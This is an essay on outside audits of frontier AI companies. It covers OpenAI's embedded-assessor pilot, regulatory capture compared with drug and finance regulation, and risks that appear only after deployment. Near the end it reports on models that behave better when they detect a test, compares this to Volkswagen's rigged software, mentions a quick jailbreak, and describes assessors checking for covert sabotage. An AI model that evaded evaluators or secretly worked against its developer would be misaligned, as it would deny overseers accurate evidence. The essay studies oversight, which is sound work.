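OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors in September. The principles included time for the company to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is a common courtesy for security flaws, because publishing one too early helps attackers. It would be harder to defend if assessors found that the company had ignored its own safety rules.

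On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes them as a pilot. Each one covers a different part of its work:

- **Apollo Research** will place six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice. Apollo will publish two reports.
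- **METR** will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Within the agreed access, it sets its own priorities. The two have provisionally agreed on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.
- **Transluce**, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests OpenAI uses for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. A longer assessment should follow in early 2027.
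- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI to monitor and debug training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings.

Only the first three look much like audits. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says Goodfire's role resembles contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which suggests Goodfire values its independence.

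In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce sets out its terms and is unusually frank about their limits. It takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Its staff can see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. OpenAI also approves each Transluce employee and may screen them for conflicts of interest as well as security.

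Transluce controls what its report says, with two exceptions. OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction is serious, because finding risks from internal deployment was one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators. Transluce will, however, disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which is more than METR and Redwood could disclose in the summer.

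Apollo has similar protection. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, and readers would then know that information was missing but not what it was.

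Disputes at Transluce can go up to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, a body of the OpenAI Foundation's board that will also receive the full, unredacted report. The committee somewhat resembles a listed company's audit committee. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers the committee's record mixed. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and met no resistance. But the group also sees warning signs that OpenAI's non-profit parent may not be exercising enough independent oversight, and cites the events around the Hugging Face attack.

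### Who may talk to whom

Critics complain most about assessors' limited access to OpenAI's staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees matter because they tell evaluators what they are missing. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

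Under that rule, an employee could hardly report a problem quietly. At Boeing, over a quarter of the certifying employees who answered the survey already worried about the consequences of speaking up.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation can't be independent if the company controls so much of its scope. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, so the article's conclusion calls for some caution. But OpenAI acknowledges that METR's task is narrower than the broad survey of bad behaviour METR proposed in October. The magazine also notes that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site in total. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers.

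Zvi approves of the four organizations and is glad the work is happening, but he objects mainly that the program falls well short of the employee-level access Altman promised. He adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's primary task. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he alleged the company had suffered 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and had put growth ahead of safety. An audit of OpenAI's conduct could have tested the claim about growth more directly than an audit of its models.

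OpenAI says assessors receive some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, described these as among its most sensitive tools and the most important ones for checking key safety claims. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expected to deepen its relationships with assessors.

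This is a reasonable defence of a pilot, since four teams will see much more than outsiders usually do and OpenAI had no legal obligation to admit them. It is less convincing as an explanation of why the pilot falls short of Altman's promise, because a company can give an evaluator a Slack account without industry standards. OpenAI says the agreements support its commitments under the White House document it signed in late September. That document asked only for an independent auditor or evaluator, and OpenAI has probably met that lower standard.

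The dispute became more bitter because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the outside investigators, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he saw evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

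Zvi reports that the ostensible reason for the dismissals was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety. OpenAI may have had good grounds, since safety researchers can breach confidentiality too, and people who lost their jobs are not neutral witnesses. But the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking freely to the new assessors. OpenAI could reduce that risk by stating clearly what staff may tell an assessor without permission.

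### Safeguards that AI auditors have and lack

The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI include few of the safeguards that researchers have tested in other fields.

| Safeguard | Evidence from other fields | Anthropic and Accenture | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider picks the auditor | Worked in Gujarat as part of a package | No | No |
| The company doesn't pay the auditor | Worked in Gujarat as part of a package; studies of bond ratings disagree | No | Yes for Transluce, apart from computing costs |
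| A second team repeats some of the work | Worked in Gujarat as part of a package | Not in the announced terms | Not in the announced terms |
| A public body inspects the auditors | PCAOB studies suggest that it helps | No | No |
| The auditor has no other business with the company | Congress restricted such business after Enron | No | Varies; OpenAI's protocols cover disclosure of conflicts |
| The auditor can reveal what the company withheld | Little direct evidence | Standards not settled | Yes for Apollo and Transluce, within limits |

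Medicine has close equivalents of the first two. A drug company can't choose its reviewers at the FDA, and it pays the same fee whether or not they approve the drug. Listed companies choose and pay their auditors, as AI companies do, but the PCAOB inspects those auditors, and rules limit what else they may sell to the companies they audit. Frontier AI lacks these institutions, while the pressure on its auditors is much the same as it was in Gujarat or at the rating agencies. This makes it more exposed to auditor capture than either sector in 2026.

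AI companies could adopt some of the missing safeguards without waiting for a law. They could pay into a common fund, as Anthropic has suggested, and stop hiring evaluators with which they do other business. Having an outsider assign auditors would require someone with authority over the companies. California is considering a proposal for the state to do this, although Scholl's worry that assignment would weaken competition between auditors would apply there too. Repeat checks would be simpler. OpenAI will soon have several assessors working on its models and could let one repeat a random sample of another's tests.

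## Who influences the people who write the rules?

Auditors check companies against rules that other people write. A company that wants an easier audit can therefore try to influence the legislators and officials who decide what the audit must cover, rather than the auditor. AI companies are lobbying in Washington more than ever, but drug makers and banks have lobbied there for decades, and lobbying alone doesn't prove capture.

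### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a high standard of proof. Anyone who alleges capture should show three things:

1. What the public interest required, stated clearly enough that a critic could prove it wrong.
2. That policy moved away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted.
3. That the industry deliberately pushed for the move, and pushed effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

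A rule that benefits an industry isn't proof of capture, since officials make mistakes and a rule that serves the public can also suit some companies. Motive isn't proof either. Carpenter and Moss compare evidence of motive to a murder case in which neighbours heard the victim arguing with his son a few days earlier. The police have good reason to question the son, but no court should convict him because of the argument.

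Scholars have often accepted weaker evidence of capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new federal railroad commission, because the commission would come to share the railroads' view as it got older. Writers have quoted his letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it shows only what one interested observer expected. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which Stigler cited for keeping new airlines out, comes closer to proven capture than any other American case, yet even there they find proof that airlines caused the policy elusive.

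A standard this strict will miss some real capture, because companies rarely write down what they are doing. Carpenter and Moss accept this because they think capture is wrongly diagnosed much more often than it is missed.

Moss and Carpenter also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is weak if a rule does less good than it could but the public is still better off with it, and strong if the public would be better off with the rule scrapped or replaced. Later in the book, they suggest that most regulatory systems are weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common. Capture can also mean too little regulation. They call it "corrosive" capture when, for example, an industry persuades an agency to stop enforcing a law.

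The public interest is especially hard to define for AI. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests measuring it by the laws Congress has passed. This works for medicines because the law requires evidence that a drug is effective, so a researcher can check whether the FDA has approved drugs without it. Congress has passed no comparable law on frontier AI, so there is no agreed standard for judging whether policy has departed from the public interest.

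The executive order of June 2026 is one of the better candidates for capture in AI policy, but it still falls short of the standard. The government's time to review a new model shrank from 90 days to 30. This moved policy towards what the companies wanted, and they seem to have helped bring it about. But nobody has shown that the public needed the longer review, and the evidence of the companies' role comes from press reports.

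### What people in AI policy say

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Each interviewee saw a table of ways an industry can influence policy and said which mattered most in AI. Two of the researchers then coded the transcripts independently.

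The number of interviews that named each channel varied widely:

- **Agenda-setting (15):** steering which problems officials discuss and how. Companies often tell them, for example, that regulation would cost the United States an AI race with China.
- **Advocacy (13):** private meetings, dinners and briefings.
- **Academic capture (10):** paying for research, or supplying computing power that universities can't afford.
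- **Information management (9):** holding back facts about how a company built its model while publicizing its good uses.
- **Status (7):** benefiting from officials' respect for famous executives and technical experts.
- **Media capture (7):** influencing press coverage, which in turn influences officials.
- **Donations and gifts (4):** giving money, or favours such as invitations to speak.
- **Procedural obstruction (1):** slowing the work of the bodies that set AI standards.
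- **Information overload (1):** sending officials more material than they can assess.

Most of the leading channels of influence depend on knowledge and access rather than gifts of money. A former congressional staffer compared debating technical details with AI companies to debating the military about its own statistics, because the other side knows more and can always produce new numbers. The staffer also recalled a hearing with former officials who now worked for a cryptocurrency exchange. They mixed useful expertise with points that helped the company, and legislators without expertise can't easily separate the two.

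These numbers reflect what experts considered important, not how often companies used each channel or whether it worked, and the table shown to interviewees may have prompted some of their answers. Most interviewees did not believe that US AI policy was captured at the time, though many worried about the industry's influence. They mainly feared weak rules or none, whereas Stigler's theory predicts strict rules that keep newcomers out. Nobody has asked a similar group the same questions about medicines or banking, so the interviews can't show that AI companies have more influence than drug makers or banks.

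### A hundred news articles

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, published in June 2026 by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, counts what they call capture mechanisms in 100 news articles. The researchers first listed 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what AI can do. They then picked 25 articles at random from 100 that experts had collected while discussing capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports on AI regulation from around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

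Two members of the team coded each article separately. They recorded exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, at least one in common in another 44, and none in common in 35. They then discussed every disagreement and kept only the labels that both accepted. This left 249 instances, 79 from the experts' 25 articles and 170 from Reuters.

The results depended heavily on how the team chose articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but 3% of those from Reuters. Officials moving to industry or back appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. Somebody who collects articles about capture will naturally collect ones that mention lobbying, so the total of 249 is a poor measure of how common any tactic is.

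The list also covers much that Carpenter and Moss would not call capture. It includes breaking existing laws, but a company that violates copyright hasn't changed copyright law. It also includes governments that adopt the industry's arguments, but a minister who warns that regulation stifles innovation may be repeating what a company told her, or may have believed it for years.

Birhane and colleagues state that they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether these mechanisms affected any rule. Their conclusion that policymakers should treat the situation as an emergency is therefore stronger than their count supports. Their list of mechanisms is more useful as a guide to what investigators should look for.

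Measuring a change in policy would take a different kind of study. A researcher could follow one bill from its first draft to its final text, record which company asked for each change, and check whether legislators had other reasons to agree. The EU's AI Act offers two promising cases. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described companies trying to raise the amount of computing power at which a model counts as advanced under the Act, so that fewer models would qualify. Birhane and colleagues cite a report that the human rights protections in the Act's code of practice were weakened in successive drafts until they became optional.

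### What the industries spend

US companies must disclose what they spend on federal lobbying, so this is the easiest kind of influence to compare. In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record for each, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These amounts total $5.79 million. The headline's $7.5 million comes from a watchdog group, and the gap reflects the companies' different accounting methods.

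Drug companies spend far more on lobbying than AI companies do. The drug industry's total for 2025 was a record, according to OpenSecrets' *Drug Companies Boosted Lobbying by 23 Percent Ahead of TrumpRX Launch* (2026). The figures for PhRMA, the drug makers' main trade association, come from Bloomberg Government's *PhRMA Lobbying Remains Near Record High, PBMs Drop* (2026). The figures for the two AI companies come from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* and Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

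| Federal lobbying | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug and health-product industry | $457.3 million | Over $131 million |
| PhRMA alone | Nearly $38 million | Over $12.2 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $1.6 million |
| OpenAI | Nearly $3 million | $1 million |

In early 2026 the drug industry therefore spent about 50 times as much as Anthropic and OpenAI together. Finance, insurance and real estate companies also spend far more than the two AI companies. They have reported more than $500 million a year in recent years, and OpenSecrets has long ranked them as the largest source of federal campaign money.

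But comparing two companies with whole industries is hardly fair. OpenSecrets counts 17 drug companies that joined TrumpRx, the White House's drug-pricing program. Together they spent more than $130 million in 2025, or about $7.6 million each. Anthropic spent $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), and had spent $5.64 million by the end of September. At that rate, it will spend about $7.5 million in 2026, roughly the average for those drug companies in 2025.

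A broader count also narrows the gap. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, and that Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. Fortune (2026) reports that six companies, including those three, OpenAI and Anthropic, employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, employed 174 of them, but both also lobby on matters that have little to do with frontier AI.

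Spending is a poor measure of lobbying success. Federal reports don't even show whether a company supported or opposed a bill, as KNSI notes. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic lobbied in 2025 against a federal bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. The spending totals don't separate this money from money spent on the opposite side. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety, was therefore oversimplifying when he told Infobae that all the money is on the side of no regulation.

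Donors can also influence politicians without giving them money. In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, announced that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. The firm has since joined Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, in backing a political fund that has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry. A legislator might drop a bill to avoid becoming the fund's target, and donation records would not show why.

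The drug industry's record suggests that lobbying is often effective but can fail. Brody Mullins, who has written a book on Washington lobbyists, says in the Washington Examiner's *Federal lobbying hit record $4.4 billion in 2024* that drug companies "have won almost every issue". Yet in 2022, despite the industry's strong objections, Congress let Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, negotiate some drug prices. PhRMA, the industry's trade group, is now fighting a proposal to tie American prices to lower ones abroad.

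Companies that sign TrumpRx pricing and manufacturing agreements can avoid certain tariffs until January 2029, a concession that KNSI says could be worth billions. The companies lobbied heavily while the White House was designing the program, but the government also wanted the lower prices it got in return, so the concession may have been an ordinary bargain. Much drug lobbying concerns prices rather than the FDA's standards of proof, so it is weak evidence of whether the industry has captured drug approval.

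### Who pays and hires the regulators

Drug companies also pay for much of the FDA's work. In the agency's budget summaries from the early 2020s, industry fees covered a little under half of its total spending and about two thirds of its spending on human drugs. The fee doesn't depend on the decision, so a single reviewer gains nothing by being lenient, but the agency as a whole is more exposed to industry influence. Congress must renew the fee program every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its review goals with the industry. This gives drug makers a say in how fast the agency promises to work, which few other regulated industries have.

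A critic who calls this capture would have to show that the faster reviews since 1992 did more harm than good, and that Congress would not have sped them up just to help patients.

AI companies pay no comparable fees because no federal agency approves their models. But one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that some government jobs have no public funding or require an outside funder, and companies can fund them. This brings in technical skill that agencies badly need. However, the former congressional staffer thought that more technical expertise in congressional offices made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. That might be because experts recognize unworkable rules, or because they share the industry's assumptions.

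Staff moves raise a similar problem, because an official who hopes for a job in industry might treat a future employer leniently. In *Future jobs of FDA's haematology-oncology reviewers* (2016), Bien and Prasad traced 55 people who had reviewed drugs for cancer and blood disorders. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 later worked or consulted for the drug industry. This shows a possible motive, but they did not test whether those 15 had been more lenient. Someone who has spent years judging cancer drugs also has few other places to use that knowledge.

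Studies of how financial regulators behave are more reassuring than the usual suspicion that they go easy on future employers. In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Those who later joined law firms that defend companies against the SEC had, on average, pursued their cases more aggressively than the other lawyers. The likely reason is that law firms want to hire people who have proved to be formidable opponents. In Washington, however, the evidence fitted the suspicion of leniency better.

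Bank regulators show a similar pattern. In *The revolving door and worker flows in banking regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) used published CVs to trace moves between regulators and the private sector. More regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what one would expect if banks were rewarding leniency. The researchers think "regulatory schooling" explains the results better: regulators gain from complex rules because employers value their knowledge of them more. Officials could then make rules more complicated than necessary, which would hurt the public without favouring the banks.

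Officials have made such moves to AI companies too, but there are no comparable studies of them. Anthropic hired Elizabeth Kelly, who had led the federal institute that tested AI models, and other former Biden administration officials. Microsoft hired a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. In France, the former digital minister Cédric O joined the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. His case is stronger evidence than the others because it links a former official to a specific provision that would have helped his company.

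Interviewees disagreed about how much these moves mattered in AI policy in 2024. One expected them to become as common as in the defence industry once there were rules, because the people who wrote the first ones would be in great demand to interpret them. The finance studies suggest that such demand need not make rule-writers lenient. Political contacts can lose their value after an election. According to Albergotti, officials in the Trump White House complained about Anthropic's Biden-era hires, so the hires may have lost the company goodwill as well as bringing it expertise.

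AI policy does not look more captured than drug or financial policy on the measures available for all three sectors. The drug and financial industries spend more on lobbying, and drug makers also fund their regulator. AI companies may have an advantage in information, which Wei and colleagues' interviewees stressed. Spending reports don't capture this advantage. It could matter more while the first rules are being written, because legislators have fewer independent experts to consult on AI than on medicines.

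### When companies ask for audits

OpenAI and Anthropic have both backed laws that would require outside audits of companies like themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI supported the audit requirement in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress. An independent organization would have to judge whether a developer's safety measures keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time OpenAI had supported a federal requirement of this kind. This support may count against the idea that AI companies have captured their regulators, since a company that had done so would not obviously want an auditor as well.

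The companies may mean what they say. A policy analyst told Wei and colleagues that some sincerely want public safety to be a priority. Anthropic's campaign to preserve state AI laws is some evidence for this, because it annoyed an administration with considerable power over the company and left Anthropic exposed to more regulation. People who build a dangerous technology may also worry about it more than legislators do. Still, Anthropic's reputation for safety helps it attract customers and staff, so its sincerity and its commercial interest are hard to tell apart.

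Stigler would have suspected that the companies wanted protection from rivals. This motive came up in only three of the 17 interviews, and two of those experts doubted it. One said that AI companies were not yet commercially successful enough to need protection, which is much less true in 2026 than it was in early 2024. The other, an economist, argued that regulation adds little to the barrier to entry when training a model costs a billion dollars. A hypothetical $5 million audit would add only 0.5% to that cost. It would add 25% for a start-up that trained a model for $20 million, but the FRONTIER Act's audits would apply only to the largest companies.

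An audit law could still hurt rivals of the same size. The former congressional staffer suggested that large companies like to turn their existing practices into law, because they then spend little more while their competitors must catch up. A developer with a big safety team would gain an advantage over one without. The public might gain too if the practices were good, and by Carpenter and Moss's definition that would not be capture, whatever the company's motive.

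The companies may also expect some regulation and prefer a mild version. OpenAI's position fits this explanation well. It supports the audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, which would also make developers publish reports on their models and disclose safety incidents. It wants leading developers to cooperate on industry standards, which auditors might then apply. It has lobbied on safety oversight and on antitrust protection for sharing information, and that protection would make cooperation easier. Wei and colleagues add that many AI companies support regulation much less in private than in public.

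AI companies may support audits for mixed reasons, much as drug makers accepted FDA fees that cost them money but got them faster reviews. OpenAI and Anthropic have different histories, so a single motive probably doesn't explain both companies' behavior. A preference for a mild rule explains OpenAI's conduct better than it explains Anthropic's lobbying for the states.

The companies' positions on the details of audit rules would reveal more about their motives than their support for audits in general. A developer that mainly wanted a mild law would welcome compulsory audits but resist letting anyone else choose the auditor, because the Gujarat trial suggests that who chooses the auditor can determine how honest an audit is. Developers' responses to California's proposal for the state to assign auditors would test whether this is what they want.

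## Which risks can be found before release?

An honest auditor working under good rules can still miss a risk that appears only in real use. Medicines have such risks too, although people who argue that AI governance is more exposed treat them as a special weakness of AI. A short calculation gives a rough idea of how much harm a drug trial can miss.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a drug severely damages the liver of some proportion *p* of the people who take it. A trial gives the drug to *n* people, and none of them suffers the damage. The highest value of *p* that still fits this result follows in four steps:

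1. The chance that any one patient escapes harm is 1 − p, so the chance that all n patients escape is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. By convention, statisticians reject a value of p if it would make a clean trial less than 5% likely. The highest value they can't reject is therefore the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
3. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3.
4. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

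Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it for groups of more than 30 patients and urges doctors and surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero.

Phase 3 trials usually have at most 3,000 patients. If none of the 3,000 suffers liver damage, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at the 95% confidence level. If a million people later take the drug, up to about 1,000 of them could suffer liver damage that the trial did not detect.

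Many drugs reach the market with fewer patients than that. For a drug that people will take for months or years for a condition that isn't life-threatening, the FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) generally recommends testing 1,500 people. Only 300 to 600 of them need to take it for six months, and only 100 for a year. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, counted the people tested for each of the 498 new medicines that the European Union approved from 2011 to 2023. The rule of three turns these numbers into limits on what a clean result can prove:

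| Group tested | People | Highest rate of harm that a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| FDA recommendation for a full year's use | 100 | 1 in 33 |
| EU medicines for rare diseases (median) | 333 | About 1 in 110 |
| FDA recommendation for long-term drugs, all patients | 1,500 | 1 in 500 |
| Other EU medicines (median) | 1,787 | About 1 in 600 |
| Largest usual phase 3 trial | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
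| EU vaccines (median) | 9,772 | About 1 in 3,300 |

The European figures include everyone who took even one dose, so they overstate how thoroughly medicines were tested for harms that build up slowly. The median number of people tested per new medicine also fell, from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally fewer than 900 from 2017 onwards. This doesn't necessarily mean regulators have become lax, since rare diseases have few patients to test, and the FDA accepts more uncertainty about a drug for a deadly disease that has no other treatment.

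Larger trials would still miss some risks. Trials sometimes leave out very old patients, people with other illnesses and people on other medicines, who may all take the drug once it is on sale. The FDA also warns that a trial is unlikely to reveal whether pharmacists will confuse the drug with another of a similar name, because trial staff handle it under controlled conditions. Even a trial of a million patients could miss this confusion, which is a deployment-only risk in the strict sense.

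### Safety problems after approval

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, measured how often safety problems come to light after approval. They followed all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years, and counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a drug's label) and the FDA's public safety communications.

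Seventy-one of the medicines (32%) had at least one of these events. The first event typically came 4.2 years after approval, by which time many patients could have taken the drug. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, so in most cases the FDA seems to have thought that doctors could keep using the drug if they knew about the danger.

These figures count the regulator's actions, not the people harmed. An agency that monitored less closely would record fewer events, so the 32% partly reflects the FDA's continued monitoring.

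The study also found that safety events were about 1.9 times as frequent among medicines that the FDA approved close to its deadline, and 2.2 times as frequent among those with accelerated approval. However, they were less than half as frequent among medicines reviewed in under 200 days, so speed in itself doesn't seem to be the problem. A likely explanation is that easy cases go through quickly, while reviewers with a difficult case are still undecided when the deadline arrives.

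*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* finds that 36 of 52 cancer drugs with accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020, or 69%, later had a safety action, typically after 2.2 years. This share isn't comparable with Downing and colleagues' 32%, because it includes ordinary new label warnings, which they left out.

### A danger spread across many banks

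Some financial risks cannot be found by examining one company at a time. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry into the financial crisis, blamed the panic of September 2008 partly on a "tangle of interconnections" among financial institutions.

Suppose 20 banks hold similar mortgage securities, and each plans to sell them if it runs short of cash. An auditor can confirm that any one bank could sell at today's price. But if all 20 try to sell in the same week, the price collapses and none raises the cash it expected. All 20 banks' accounts could be accurate and still not show this risk.

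Better audits might still have helped in 2008, because the commission also blamed the major institutions' opaque balance sheets. But an audit of one bank's accounts can't replace a supervisor who looks at all the banks together. AI may need similar supervision as more AI agents interact. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies evaluations, told NPR that tests become less reliable as they expand from a single model to several interacting ones.

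### A million clean tests

Sample size is a smaller problem for AI than for medicine. Every observation in a drug trial needs a patient who agrees to take a risk. An AI developer can ask a model the same question thousands of times, or a million different questions, usually without endangering anyone. Automated tests are cheap to repeat, though testing by human experts is slow and expensive.

Developers still need to run a very large number of tests, because so many people use the leading systems. Suppose that 1.2 billion people use an AI system each week and that it seriously harms one in a million of them, or 1,200 people a week. By the rule of three, a developer would need about three million clean tests to rule out a rate that high, a thousand times the number of patients in a phase 3 trial at the top of the usual size range. After one million clean tests, the true rate could still be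 three in a million, or 3,600 victims a week.

Researchers may need fewer tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose a way to predict failures that haven't happened yet. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so even a question it answers safely in a test has some probability of drawing a dangerous answer. Jones and colleagues estimate this probability for each question in the sample and look at the highest.

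The highest probability of a dangerous answer to any one question rises predictably as more questions are sampled. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 questions might have a one-in-a-billion chance of drawing a dangerous answer, the riskiest of 1,000 a chance of one in a million, and the riskiest of 10,000 a chance of one in 10,000. A researcher could extend this trend to estimate the risk among ten million questions. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry, for up to about a thousand times as many questions as they had tested. A drug company can't make the same kind of forecast because it can't measure a healthy volunteer's one-in-a-million chance of liver failure.

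But this method and the rule of three both assume that the test questions resemble the ones people will later ask, and the AI risks that are harder to find arise when the two differ.

### What more tests would not reveal

People use AI systems in ways nobody planned. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users quickly taught to post abuse in 2016. The paper adds that teachers and programmers use the same model for very different work, so a good average score can hide poor results in one kind of task. Medicine has a milder form of the problem, because doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a condition its trials never covered. But a drug has fewer plausible uses than a general-purpose model, which can help with almost anything people do on a computer.

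Attackers pose a different problem. The rule of three depends on harm striking more or less at random, as it does in a drug trial, but someone who wants to misuse a model chooses questions deliberately. If one phrasing in a billion gets past the safeguards, ordinary users may never hit on it, but an attacker can search for it, use it every time and post it online. Amazon's researchers had a working jailbreak for Anthropic's Fable 5 within three days of its launch. Financial auditors also face opponents, as Enron's auditors did when the company hid its debts. Drug reviewers may face a dishonest company, but side effects don't adapt to get past the trial.

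A model may also be able to do more after release than it could in the tests. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how users can extend a model's abilities without further training, by letting it make many attempts at a problem, letting it reason for longer, or connecting it to software that gives it tools and a memory. A test of the bare model can therefore understate the danger. The EU's AI Act, however, presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Ansari suggests that an ability which would normally need 10²⁶ calculations of training might need only 10²⁴, a tenth of the EU's threshold, if the model did more computing each time somebody used it. These figures are illustrative, not measured.

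Drug makers commonly test higher doses than they intend to sell, which gives reviewers some idea of what happens when a patient takes too much. AI evaluators could likewise give a model more computing time and better tools than its first customers will have. This would reveal only some of the risks, because nobody knows what tools people will have built a year later.

The most unusual problem is that a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. NPR reports that Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to observe them unguarded. If he is right, three million tests without a failure could be of little use, since they would show only how the model behaves when it expects to be watched.

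Behavior can also change under inspection in other fields. Raji and colleagues recall that patients thought English hospitals were cleaner during inspection periods. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that cut pollution when it detected a laboratory test, a scandal that Vadlamani and colleagues cite as a precedent for rigged tests. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, and investigators could find it in the code, but an AI model might learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it, and nobody can simply read that behavior from its weights.

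Inspectors in other fields make surprise visits. An AI evaluator could try something similar by building tests from real users' requests, though a model that is good enough at spotting tests might notice those too.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals, but that it is very difficult to know whether results hold outside the settings that evaluators test. Conrad Stosz of Transluce still counts evaluations among the best evidence the industry has about safety.

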